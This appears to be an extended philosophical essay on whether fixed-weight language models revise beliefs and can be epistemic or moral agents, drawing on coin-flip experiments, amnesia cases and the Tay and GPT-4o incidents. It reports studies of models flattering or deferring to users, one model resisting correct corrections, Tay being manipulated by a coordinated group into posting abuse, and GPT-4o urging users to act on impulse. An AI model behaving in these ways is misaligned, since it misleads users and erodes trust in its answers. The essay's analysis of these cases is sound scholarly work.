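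The right size of revision also depends on how much evidence the original belief is based on. A learner at Beta(900, 100) also starts at 90%, but the same checks take it only to Beta(960, 140), or about 87%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates a language model's estimate from the amount of evidence behind it by showing the model a record of coin tosses and then adding 8, 16 or 32 new ones. The historian therefore could not learn how easily the assistant will change its answer by asking it how reliable the site is.

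A fixed system that starts afresh is back at 90% every morning, but fixed systems can sometimes revise their beliefs. The learner that moved to 63% only added to two counts and never changed its method. With those two counts in a notes file, the assistant could start Tuesday at 63%. Even without notes, it might have made the same revision on Monday, when all 100 checks were in its context.

### How well models revise

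That possibility needs evidence. Experiments with coins closely resemble the historian's case because a coin that lands heads or tails is mathematically the same as a source that is right or wrong.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that several small open models gave to heads. When the researchers described a coin's bias in words, the versions without instruction training mostly ignored the description and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing them actual flips worked better. Three flips improved the predictions noticeably, but even after 100 they did not fully match the coin's bias.

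Gupta and colleagues then used a run of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. The Beta rule fitted the models' predictions best when it multiplied both counts by a number γ slightly below 1 before adding each new flip, so that old flips gradually lost weight. If γ were 0.95, for example, the counts of a learner that started from Beta(9, 1) would never total more than 20, however many checks it saw. Discounting old checks is sensible if the website may be getting better or worse, but it wastes evidence if the site's quality is stable.

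The researchers concluded that the models' errors came mostly from poor starting assumptions and that the updating itself was roughly right. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) reported less accurate updating in *BayesBench*. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 flips one message at a time and compared each prediction with the Beta rule. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller ones stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The models didn't have to count the flips, because the last message stated the totals so far.

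The average error also depended on how the flips were divided among messages. For a model with 3 billion weights, it was about 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten flips per message and 18 with all 100 in one message. A rational learner's estimate should not depend on this division. But the models were older and fairly small, and both experiments measured the probability of the next word, which gave the models no chance to work anything out. A current assistant that can run code could calculate 69/110. The coin experiments therefore support the claim that fixed weights allow revision, but they don't show how accurately today's assistants revise.

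Most users just say that a source is bad, without pasting in 100 checks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied that situation in four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. The models gave way to users, but far more often to a source that the prompt presented as credible. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had been right more often before. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so the models were probably not just trying to please the user.

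This is encouraging, but a model can also be too hard to correct. In a further comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for these the added claim gave the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore resisting good corrections along with bad ones. System prompts that told models to defer less to users also made them follow credible sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated.

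Shapira and colleagues found a partial explanation in two smaller open models. Out of billions of weights, they set 1,000 that supported deference to users to zero. The models then deferred less, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, textbooks and tools. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the context. This suggests that a model may handle "this site is unreliable" somewhat differently from a list of 100 checks, although the experiment didn't compare the two directly.

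So the assistant's agreement on Monday is weak evidence that it assessed anything. The historian could find out more by telling it, without any evidence, that a good archive is unreliable. If it drops the archive as readily as it dropped the website, it is following her and not the checks. The way a person is labelled can strongly affect whether a model follows them. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models received conflicting advice from a person and from another language model. When a model changed its answer, the odds that it moved towards the person were about 14 times higher if the person was called an expert instead of a friend. The effect persisted when the expert was wrong. This is not necessarily a fault, since experts usually deserve more trust and the model couldn't tell which ones were mistaken.

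Other experiments found inconsistencies that are harder to excuse. The order of the historian's checks makes no difference to Beta(69, 41), but *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that the same evidence can have a different effect if it comes first. In two pairs of models, letting the model write out its reasoning reduced this bias by about half a deciban, or a factor of about 1.12 in the odds. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence and accuracy, although it should have changed neither.

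The assistant may also keep acting on a false belief after correcting what it says. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compared the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with their behavior after long debates or reading, and found that either could shift without the other. The historian should therefore pay more attention to which sites the assistant cites for the rest of Monday than to its promise to stop citing this one.

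### Whether the assistant is a knower

Suppose the assistant passes these tests, revising well on Monday but losing the revision overnight. Theories of knowledge and epistemic agency still disagree about such an assistant.

The most permissive account is reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend it, so a system with fixed weights can have justified beliefs. The assistant's beliefs about ships are unjustified because the site is so often wrong, and the same would be true of a person who trusted the site. If the assistant takes the date of a treaty from a reliable encyclopedia, its belief is justified.

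Reliabilists have long had trouble saying which process produced a belief. "Looking it up on this site" gives the right answer 60% of the time, but "looking it up on a reference site" might well give the right answer 90% of the time. Under the second description, the assistant's trust on Tuesday is reasonable. The first description is the better one to use because of the checks, but the assistant doesn't have them on Tuesday.

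Reliabilism is also mainly a theory of justified belief and knowledge, and tracking the truth seems insufficient for agency. A good thermometer tracks the temperature but isn't an agent. If tracking the truth is enough to make the assistant a knower, being a knower in that sense doesn't imply that it can be criticised for what it believes.

Ernest Sosa, another American philosopher, accepts much of this but distinguishes two levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, as an archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill rather than a lucky gust. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent view of one's own belief and of how reliable its source is. An assistant that reads a port register correctly could have animal knowledge of what the register records, if it has beliefs at all. If it can also explain accurately why the register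 deserves more trust than the website, it has at least something like reflective knowledge.

By Tuesday the assistant has a false view of its source, which is arguably worse than having none. Sosa's distinction doesn't by itself require reflective knowledge to last, and people forget things too. But this knowledge would help the historian mainly by stopping the assistant from repeating the mistake with the next ship, and it disappears before the next ship comes up.

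Some philosophers require more, because they connect epistemic agency with responsibility for one's beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, treats it as control over forming and revising beliefs, and doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs formed under influences they cannot control. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science does not support this. She is free to change her mind, but propaganda and a one-sided online environment can make that much harder. Coeckelbergh discusses people like Claire and leaves open whether an AI system could itself be an epistemic agent.

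One objection is that nobody has direct control over belief. Claire can't decide to believe something the way she can decide to raise her arm. If people can control their beliefs at all, that control must be something weaker, such as their beliefs changing when their assessment of the evidence changes. The assistant may have that much control during the conversation.

The assistant has more trouble with what B. Scot Rousse of UC Berkeley calls epistemic answerability, which includes forming commitments, keeping them over time, detecting conflicts between them and revising them. On Monday the assistant arguably detected a conflict and revised what it said, but on Tuesday it didn't keep to the revision. If the historian asks why it went back to the website, it can't give a true explanation, because it has no record of Monday. Claire may relapse too, but someone can remind her of what she said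 and ask what changed. If the assistant has no notes, the historian can correct it again but can't hold it to anything it said before.

Notes would help with this. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a software layer that gives a model a persistent store, a defined rule for revising its contents, and a way to acknowledge corrections openly. The tests used artificial data on a single machine, so they show that one can build such a layer, but not how well it would work for a historian. With such a layer, she could at least ask the assistant about Monday and get an answer based on a record.

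In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) avoid most of these disputes by using a functional definition. They define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. They distinguish this from a narrower sense of epistemic agency, which involves reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs, and caution that it is still disputed whether AI systems have it.

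Under the functional definition, the assistant that answers one question at a time is a doubtful case because the historian directs the work. If she instead let it search archives for weeks and publish an online register of emigrant ships, it would fit the definition well, and its errors would spread to everyone who uses the register. This is a good reason to monitor the assistant, but it doesn't show that the assistant can reflect on its beliefs, as readers may easily assume when they see the phrase "epistemic agent". Marchal and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a separate matter that requires competence, falsifiability and good epistemic conduct.

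### Whether an agent must be able to revise its standards

Peter Kahl defends a much stricter view in a 2026 preprint that has not gone through peer review. He separates epistemic maintenance systems, which optimise within standards they inherited, from generative systems, which can revise those standards when they break down. Under his "Duck Criterion", a system that can't revise its standards is a maintenance system, however complex and adaptive its behaviour. The name comes from an earlier preprint by Kahl in which a philosopher watches a duck groom its feathers and wonders whether this expresses agency or only maintenance.

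A companion preprint by Kahl puts the distinction formally. Let L be the function that evaluates the possible ways a system *S* could behave, and let O(*S*) be everything that *S* can operate on. For current AI systems, Kahl says, L ∉ O(*S*): the system selects behaviour by criteria from outside and can't change them. A generative system would need L ∈ O(*S*), and its revisions would have to come from the system itself and respond to evidence. He concludes that intelligent behaviour doesn't imply epistemic agency and that current systems lack epistemic authority. (He also holds that responsibility stays with whoever controls the standards.)

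Concluding from this that the assistant isn't an epistemic agent requires two more premises: that epistemic agency requires the ability to revise one's own standards, and that the assistant lacks that ability. The conclusion follows as long as "standards" means the same thing in both.

The argument has trouble here. During training, the developer's procedure uses L to score the model's outputs. The assistant can't change that measure, as Kahl says, but on Tuesday nothing is using it to adjust the assistant either. The standards that govern its conclusions about ships are its tendencies to give some kinds of evidence more weight than others, and Monday's conversation did change how much weight it gave the website.

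Kahl could reply that the site's reliability is only one more belief, and that the Beta learner's move from 90% to 63% is first-order learning because it followed a fixed rule. The reply is fair, so we need a case where the rule itself is inadequate. Suppose 50 of the historian's checks were on steamships and 50 on sailing ships, and the site was right about 45 of the steamships and only 15 of the sailing ships. The total is still 60 correct, so a learner with one pair of counts still estimates the site's reliability at 63% for everything.

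A learner that noticed the difference would keep separate counts for steamships and sailing ships. If both start at Beta(9, 1), the steamship counts end at Beta(54, 6), a mean of 90%, and the sailing ship counts end at Beta(24, 36), a mean of 40%. A "yes" for a sailing ship would now be a slight reason to think the answer is no. This learner has changed what it counts as the same kind of evidence, which is close to Bateson's Learning II.

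A language model with all 100 checks in its context isn't limited to one pair of counts, and its fixed weights don't prevent it from finding this pattern. If the historian suggested the split, the new standard would come from her, and Kahl wouldn't count it. Prompts can supply such standards. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses one that tells a model to treat its previous answer as a prior and to update more for more reliable sources. But if the assistant found the split unprompted, it would be harder to say that the revision came from outside, because although its ability to find such patterns came from training, the historian's did too.

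We therefore need to test whether the assistant can revise its standards within a conversation. Its inability to change its training objective doesn't settle the question. Kahl's second premise is more plausible for standards that last beyond a conversation. The assistant without notes will start Wednesday trusting every part of the site equally, whatever it worked out on Tuesday.

His first premise is hard to apply to people, because anyone who revises one standard has to rely on others to do it. The historian can stop trusting port records if she finds that clerks falsified them, but she would discover this by comparing documents and looking for contradictions, as she learned to do as a student. Nobody revises all their standards at once, so the requirement has to be a matter of degree, and Kahl's distinction between maintenance and generative systems leaves open how much revision is enough.

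In another preprint, *Episodic Agency and the Epistemic Conditions of Responsibility*, Kahl (2026) argues that human agency is itself only occasional. On his account, most of what people do follows norms they inherited, and agency matters only when those norms fail and a person has to take ownership of new ones. The historian therefore doesn't exercise much agency on an ordinary day in the archive either. Kahl can answer that she can revise her standards when they fail, while the assistant cannot. But in the same preprint he criticises other philosophers for treating agency as a capacity that people have all the time, so he would need to explain why an unused capacity makes such a difference here. The fair comparison is between what the historian and the assistant each do when a standard has visibly failed.

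Kahl is right that adaptive behaviour alone doesn't show that a system can revise its standards, and experiments by Shapira and colleagues independently support this caution. But his division into two classes is too crude for these cases. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* places current systems in a "no-man's land", where they are intelligent and pursue goals but are not clearly competent to govern themselves. The historian's assistant seems to belong there. The historian could give it the 100 checks without mentioning steam or sail and see whether it finds the pattern. She could then give it a second website with a different hidden pattern, first in the same conversation and then in a new one, to see whether it has started looking for such patterns by itself.

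## People with amnesia and the conditions of moral agency

Some people with brain damage can understand a correction and act on it, but lose all memory of it within minutes. Like the historian's assistant, they begin each day without what they worked out the day before. If a moral agent must be able to keep what it learns from its mistakes, these people are not moral agents. Anyone who defends that requirement must accept this or explain why people with this kind of amnesia are an exception.

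### Henry Molaison

The best-known person with amnesia was Henry Molaison, an American known in the scientific literature as H.M. until his death in 2008. He had severe epilepsy, and in 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to stop the seizures by removing tissue deep in the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. This included much of the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. The seizures became rarer, but Molaison remembered almost nothing that happened to him in the remaining 55 years of his life. He could hold a conversation as long as nothing distracted him, but a few minutes later he would not know it had happened. He still had his language, his intelligence and much of what he had learned before the operation, and people who worked with him found him gentle and courteous.

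He mainly lost the ability to add to his episodic memory, which Craver and Rosenbaum (2018), in *Consent without memory*, describe as the capacity to remember knowingly one's experiences of specific events. Some people with amnesia also lose their memories of earlier events. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981, and with it the ability to relive events from any part of his life. His intellect and language were intact, and he was polite and cooperative, though quieter than the thrill-seeker he had been. The philosopher Carl Craver objects to the claim that such people are stuck in the present. In Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, he says that people who make this claim haven't tested what someone with amnesia knows about time.

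Suppose a neighbour tells a man with Molaison's condition that she is ill and asks him to keep it to himself. A minute later his sister walks in, and he tells her because he likes having news. The next morning he finds a get-well card on the table, works out who it is for and mentions the illness to the postman. He knowingly ignored the neighbour's request when he told his sister, but he no longer knew about it when he told the postman.

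In 1962 the British philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two reasons we might stop resenting someone. Sometimes the circumstances excuse him, because he didn't know or somebody pushed him, and we go on treating him as a responsible person. At other times we stop because of what he is, for instance a small child, and that exempts him altogether. The man's amnesia clearly excuses him on the second morning. Whether he is a moral agent depends on whether it also exempts him on the first day, when he remembered everything that mattered.

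### Moral judgement in people with amnesia

Amnesia does not seem to exempt him, since if it did, we would expect people with amnesia to have trouble telling right from wrong. *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who had lost episodic memory through damage to the hippocampus could judge a standard set of moral dilemmas. Picturing themselves vividly in the scene also made them less willing to approve of harm, as it does in other people.

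In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) compared five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an autoimmune inflammation of the brain with eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. They found a difference between the groups in only one kind of case. Each man read 50 short scenarios and said yes or no to a proposed act. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as a choice between harvesting ten and twenty bushels of turnips. In others the act was plainly wrong, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. The hard cases mostly involved killing one person to save several. In one, a submarine captain can save the crew only by shooting a dying sailor who is using up the oxygen.

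| Type of scenario | Patients who said yes | Healthy men who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| No moral content (18 scenarios) | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Moral but impersonal, such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet (11) | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal and plainly wrong (8) | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal hard cases (13) | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The patients never approved of a plainly wrong act. In the hard cases, they refused to harm anyone about twice as often as the healthy men did. This is hardly a moral defect, since many philosophers would refuse too. The patients also had higher skin conductance throughout, a sign of stronger emotional arousal.

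Many of the healthy men said that they had worked out rules as they went along, for example that it is acceptable to sacrifice someone who is already dying. The patients mostly said that they had judged each case by what felt right. Poor memory may have kept the patients from forming rules, because it is hard to build a consistent policy from cases one has forgotten. But McCormick and colleagues asked about strategies only after all 50 scenarios, so a patient could have used a rule and forgotten it.

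The study is also limited evidence about Molaison, because its patients were less impaired than he was. Their hippocampi were on average 17% smaller than the healthy men's on the left side and 12% smaller on the right, and their recall was poor but not absent. *Episodic processes in moral decisions* (Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie, 2021) calls earlier findings on amnesia and moral judgement inconsistent, and compares personal with abstract versions of the same harmful act to find out why.

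Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is more worrying. In an earlier study with the same scenarios, six patients with such damage approved of the harmful act in 70.5% of the hard cases. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review from 2018, reports that patients with this damage often behave inappropriately with strangers although they still know the social rules. In one study, these patients felt normal embarrassment when they later watched themselves on video. Patients with hippocampal damage usually know their memory is bad, and do as well as healthy people on tests of working out what others think. The groups are small and the injuries vary, but the contrast suggests that decent behaviour depends more on monitoring oneself at the time than on remembering it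 later.

### What a moral agent has to be able to do

Being responsible for one's actions takes more than being able to judge a story on a screen. Theories of responsibility add conditions, few of which mention memory.

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, argued in 1971 that persons differ from other beings in having desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want this craving not to be what moves him. Frankfurt called a being with no such preferences a wanton, because it follows whichever desire is strongest. Suppose a man with amnesia tells his sister about someone's illness because he wants to share the news. If he also wishes he weren't such a gossip, he isn't a wanton, even though he will forget all of this within hours, because Frankfurt's condition concerns how a person's desires fit together at one time.

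A language model can write that it tends to agree with people too readily and would rather not. That sentence expresses a desire about a desire only if the model has desires. Even then, the preference should affect what the model does. One could ask a model which of its tendencies it would prefer to resist, then test whether it resists them when tempted in the same conversation. A model could pass or fail this test whether its weights were fixed or it learned continually.

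John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) instead require the process that leads to an action, which they call a mechanism, to be moderately responsive to reasons. It must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and in at least one possible situation it must lead the person to act differently because there is good reason to. The man would satisfy this if hearing the neighbour say that she might lose her job would have led him to keep quiet.

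They also require the mechanism to be the person's own. He must see himself as the source of what he does and as a fair target for praise and resentment, and he must base this view on the evidence. Children usually come to see themselves this way when adults hold them responsible for things. Molaison had 27 years to form this view before his operation. The operation mainly reduced what he could draw on when he made a decision. It is hard to see why this should count as replacing the process by which he weighed considerations, and so as giving him a new mechanism that he never made his own.

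Responsiveness to reasons is fairly easy to test in a fixed model. Suppose an AI office assistant has read an employee's message about her illness, and her manager asks it why she is away. We can vary the reasons in the context, for instance by adding that she asked for privacy or that a doctor urgently needs to reach her, and see whether the answer changes. It is less clear what counts as the mechanism that responds to reasons. If it includes the operator's instructions, every new set of instructions creates a new mechanism, and responsiveness under one set shows little about responsiveness under the next.

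Ownership is a bigger obstacle. A model may write that it accepts responsibility, but a developer could have trained it to write the opposite without changing anything else about it. The statement therefore doesn't seem to rest on evidence in the way Fischer and Ravizza require. Whether design by others in itself undermines responsibility is a separate question. Ownership doesn't require continued learning either, since a person who has made a mechanism their own doesn't have to do so again every day.

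Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, examines four capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that none of them needs phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts:

- Action: acting for reasons takes beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe this.
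- Moral concepts: someone who had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. She could still know that people in pain want it to stop and that it is bad to cause it, which is enough to know her obligations.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons: an agent has to notice that the quick way home would injure a bystander, count this against going that way, and change its decision accordingly. It can get the information without feeling anything.
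- Moral understanding: an agent has to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and apply them to similar cases. These are abilities to reason.

The strongest objection is that understanding wrongness requires some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler answers that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine what its pain is like. This answer is weaker than it seems, because someone who has been in pain has something to extrapolate from. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who say that consciousness is necessary, and she probably has.

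None of the four capacities has to leave a lasting trace. McCormick and colleagues' patients show at least the beginnings of the second and third, since they rejected every plainly wrong act without a good memory. Semler says that responsiveness to reasons involves adaptability, by which she means that the agent would have decided differently if the morally relevant facts had been different. The gossiping man can meet that condition within a minute.

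*On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) concludes that current language models and reinforcement learning systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. It also concludes that they lack moral understanding and don't respond to moral reasons. If this is right, updating a model's weights every night wouldn't make it a moral agent unless the updates gave it beliefs and desires.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) come closest to making revision a requirement. They hold that a fully autonomous agent sets its own goals, has an adequate range of options, and can critically examine and change its own values. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't revise. But they don't rule out that a future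 system could be a limited kind of moral agent, even without consciousness.

How long a revision has to last matters here. Molaison could presumably have heard an argument against one of his opinions and changed his mind, but he would soon have returned to the old opinion. If a revision has to last, then he lost part of his autonomy in 1953, however thoughtfully he reasoned afterward. If it only has to guide what someone does next, a model that reconsidered its values during a conversation could also meet the requirement, and showing that models don't would take evidence about how they actually reflect. Formosa and colleagues could reply that Molaison's values were his own because he had spent years examining them. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes past revision what matters, and a being could have revised its values in the past without being able to revise them now.

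### Commitment under changing limits

Another proposal sets aside whether a system has beliefs or feelings and looks at how it copes with difficulty. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that a system is accountable if it is sufficiently committed to the relevant norms, and that this commitment is linked to a capacity he calls meta-reflection. A system has this capacity for a given goal if, when its limits change, it changes its way of thinking so that it continues to do as well as those limits allow.

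The definition builds on resource-rationality. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy open to a system with the same limits would do better at the same goal in the same environment. Almost any fact about the system can count as a limit, including hunger in a person or misleading text in a model's context. An experimenter changes one of the limits and checks whether the system switches to whatever strategy is now best. The system's meta-reflection is unbounded if it would switch after every possible change, and bounded if it would switch only after some. In the bounded case, the limits under which it fails to switch show how strong its commitment is.

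Let B(*S*) be the set of limits under which system *S* fails. *S* is more strongly committed than *T* if

B(*S*) ⊊ B(*T*)

that is, if *S* fails only under limits that also defeat *T*, and *T* fails under others besides. Suppose Ann is a vegan who would eat meat only if she were starving, while Ben would eat it if he were starving or if refusing would offend his host. Ann is more committed than Ben. Carl would hold out while starving but give in to an offended host. He is also more committed than Ben, but the definition doesn't rank him against Ann.

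Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection is necessary for commitment because a system that gives up as soon as things get difficult has at most a flimsy aspiration. He argues that it is also sufficient because a system that persists through setbacks and takes every chance to improve does all we expect of a committed person.

The man with amnesia does well by this standard if he knows about his condition. He can tell the neighbour not to confide in him, or ask her to write "private" on the card so he will see it tomorrow. Either way, he adapts his strategy to a severe limit on his memory, and he seems more committed to keeping confidences than a gossip who remembers everything. Fleig-Goldstein says we can excuse some forgetting, since nobody can train themselves to have a perfect memory.

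Fleig-Goldstein tests deployed models in the same way, by changing what is in their context. He leaves the first stage of training aside, much as one would test an adult's commitments without altering her childhood. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if the user insisted, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. He counts this as a small but genuine commitment to a norm of rationality, so on his account a fixed system can have commitments. Such commitments can be weak, as when image models apologised for drawing an elephant in a room that was supposed to have none and then drew another.

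He also says that a system has no commitments unless it can learn, learn how to learn, and so on without limit. Taken literally, this would mean that no one has commitments. It makes more sense as a requirement that a system be able to notice when its strategy is failing and try another. A model may or may not do this within a single conversation.

Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes limits that excuse an agent, limits that leave it open to blame but forgivable, and limits that show it isn't competent enough to hold responsible. He suggests that the difference depends mainly on whether the agent can improve. Limits that an agent can't reasonably improve are excusable, and limits that prevent it from improving enough undermine its competence. But a fixed model that makes the same mistake in every new conversation seems to fit both descriptions, as does a man with amnesia who betrays a confidence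 every day. A better test would be whether the agent can work around the limit, as a man with amnesia does when he refuses to hear secrets so that his forgetfulness doesn't hurt anyone.

The claim that meta-reflection is sufficient is less convincing for moral agency than for commitment. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it kept going when someone unplugged it and ordered bread when the bread ran out, but he doesn't think this would make it responsible. A chess program that played as well as possible on any computer would be thoroughly committed to winning, but it might not understand why cheating is wrong. He could reply that nothing could stick to a moral norm under every kind of pressure without understanding it. That may be true of an unbounded commitment, but the commitments he finds in language models are very limited, so we would still need separate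 evidence of understanding.

### Blame that the person will forget

Even if the man with amnesia meets all of these conditions, blaming him might seem pointless. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that praise and blame are worthwhile because they influence behaviour. On the simplest version of this view, blame makes sense only when its target can learn from it. The man will soon forget any reproach, and a fixed model without notes will not retain a complaint in its next conversation.

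But blame can be useful in the next five minutes. If the sister says "She asked you not to tell anyone", the man can be sorry and ask her not to pass the news on. People with amnesia can also learn from unpleasant experiences that they don't remember. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a hidden pin. She later refused to shake his hand, although she couldn't say why. The 2018 review reports that sad or happy film clips left patients with hippocampal damage feeling the emotion long after they had forgotten the clips. A scolding might therefore leave the man uneasy around his sister. It wouldn't teach him to keep secrets, though, because he would need to connect the unease with what he did wrong.

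The main problem with the simple view is that people often blame someone who can no longer learn. If a dying man spends his last afternoon cheating his nurse out of her savings, she is right to resent it, even though he has no time left to improve. Defenders of the view can reply that blame is justified as a general practice because it makes most people more sensitive to moral reasons. This version is more plausible, but it no longer implies that each person we blame must be able to learn from being blamed.

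Strawson's account explains the nurse's resentment. He thought resentment, gratitude and guilt are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. When we exempt someone, we stop holding these attitudes toward them and think about how to manage or treat them. The gossiping man showed indifference to his neighbour's wishes, so she can reasonably resent him. By the next day she may decide it would be unkind to bring it up, but that is a reason to keep her resentment to herself and doesn't change what he did.

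When someone with amnesia is told about an act they have forgotten, they have to take the other person's word for it, as people do when they hear what they said while drunk. They may still be ashamed. In an abstract for *WIPS*, a philosophy workshop at Washington University, Craver cites evidence that people with episodic amnesia feel and understand pride, shame and regret. This counts against the idea that people must remember an act to feel anything about having done it.

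On Strawson's account, a model would have to be capable of good or ill will as well as learning, and considerate-sounding text is weak evidence of such will. Fleig-Goldstein compares this with a dog's guilty look, which owners take as a sign that the dog knows it did wrong. Experiments have found that dogs give the same look when they have done nothing and merely expect a scolding. One could test the office assistant by accusing it of a leak that the record shows it didn't cause. If it apologises as readily as it does for a real leak, its apologies don't show that it recognises wrongdoing. Semler accepts that theories of responsibility built around emotion exclude agents that feel nothing. Those theories would exclude a model without feelings however well it learned.

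### Where the comparison with Molaison fails

Molaison's brain could still learn after the operation, whereas a deployed model's weights are fixed. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported a test in which he traced a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. His errors fell sharply over three days, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before. He also learned a few facts and could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation. So his case shows at most that a moral agent could do without forming new memories of events, not that it could do without lasting learning altogether.

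Suppose a drug stopped every lasting change in a woman's brain for an hour, but left her able to think, talk and keep track of what was going on. If she betrayed a friend's confidence during that hour, the drug would be a poor excuse, because she knew what her friend had asked and could have kept quiet. Someone who thinks that moral agency requires lasting learning could answer that she still has the capacity to learn, since the drug will wear off. Molaison's loss was permanent, but it was only partial. No human case involves a loss that is both total and permanent, so it remains possible that such a loss would matter. If the drug never wore off, though, it would be odd for the woman to be responsible for what she did in the first hour but not in the thousandth, provided that she understood her situation equally well in both.

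The other difference is where the values came from. By the time of his operation, Molaison had grown up in a family and gone to work. He had presumably made promises, broken some and seen how other people reacted. He learned what a confidence is partly by having confidences of his own to keep. A model learns about confidences from text and from a developer's rewards, and nobody trusts it with a secret before training ends. We don't know how much this matters. Some children lose much of the hippocampus very early and still learn to speak, go to ordinary schools and know a great deal about the world, so people don't seem to need detailed memories of their childhood to acquire values. But these children still live through their childhoods and learn from them throughout.

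Molaison's case is therefore a good reason to reject the common argument that a fixed model can't be a moral agent because it won't remember tomorrow what it did wrong today. He wouldn't have remembered either, and it is hard to believe that he stopped being a moral agent at 27. But we can learn almost nothing from his case about whether any particular model is a moral agent. He was responsible for what he did because he understood other people's wishes and could act on that understanding. He kept both abilities when he lost his memory, but a model that forgets as he did may have neither.

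## Tay, GPT-4o and the developer's responsibility

If a language model isn't a moral agent, someone else has to answer for the harm it does, most obviously the company that trained it. But in *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that a maker can't fairly answer for a machine that keeps learning in use, because the maker no longer controls what it does. Most current models don't learn that way, so his argument may not apply to them. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, did learn from its users, and it became abusive within a day. GPT-4o's weights, by contrast, were fixed while it was in use. It began flattering people because of an update that OpenAI released in 2025 and later withdrew.

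### How Tay learned abuse

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old woman and, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch.

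In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee explained that his team had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users but had overlooked a weakness that a coordinated group then exploited. He accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this.

Lee didn't explain what the weakness was or what changed inside Tay, and some of the abuse may have involved no learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first repeating what users said and later producing offensive conversation of its own. A program can repeat a sentence without learning from it. Producing similar sentences later, for people who didn't ask for them, is better evidence of learning.

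Tay learned from what people wrote to it. It might learn that people often said something, but nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that it could judge whether they were right or were just having fun with a chatbot. The filters could block some of the abuse, but people at Microsoft had chosen what to block.

Anyone on Twitter could see Tay's posts, but only Microsoft could correct Tay, which it did by switching the chatbot off. Lee said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Microsoft therefore had to learn from the mistake, even though Tay was the system that learned in use.

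### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

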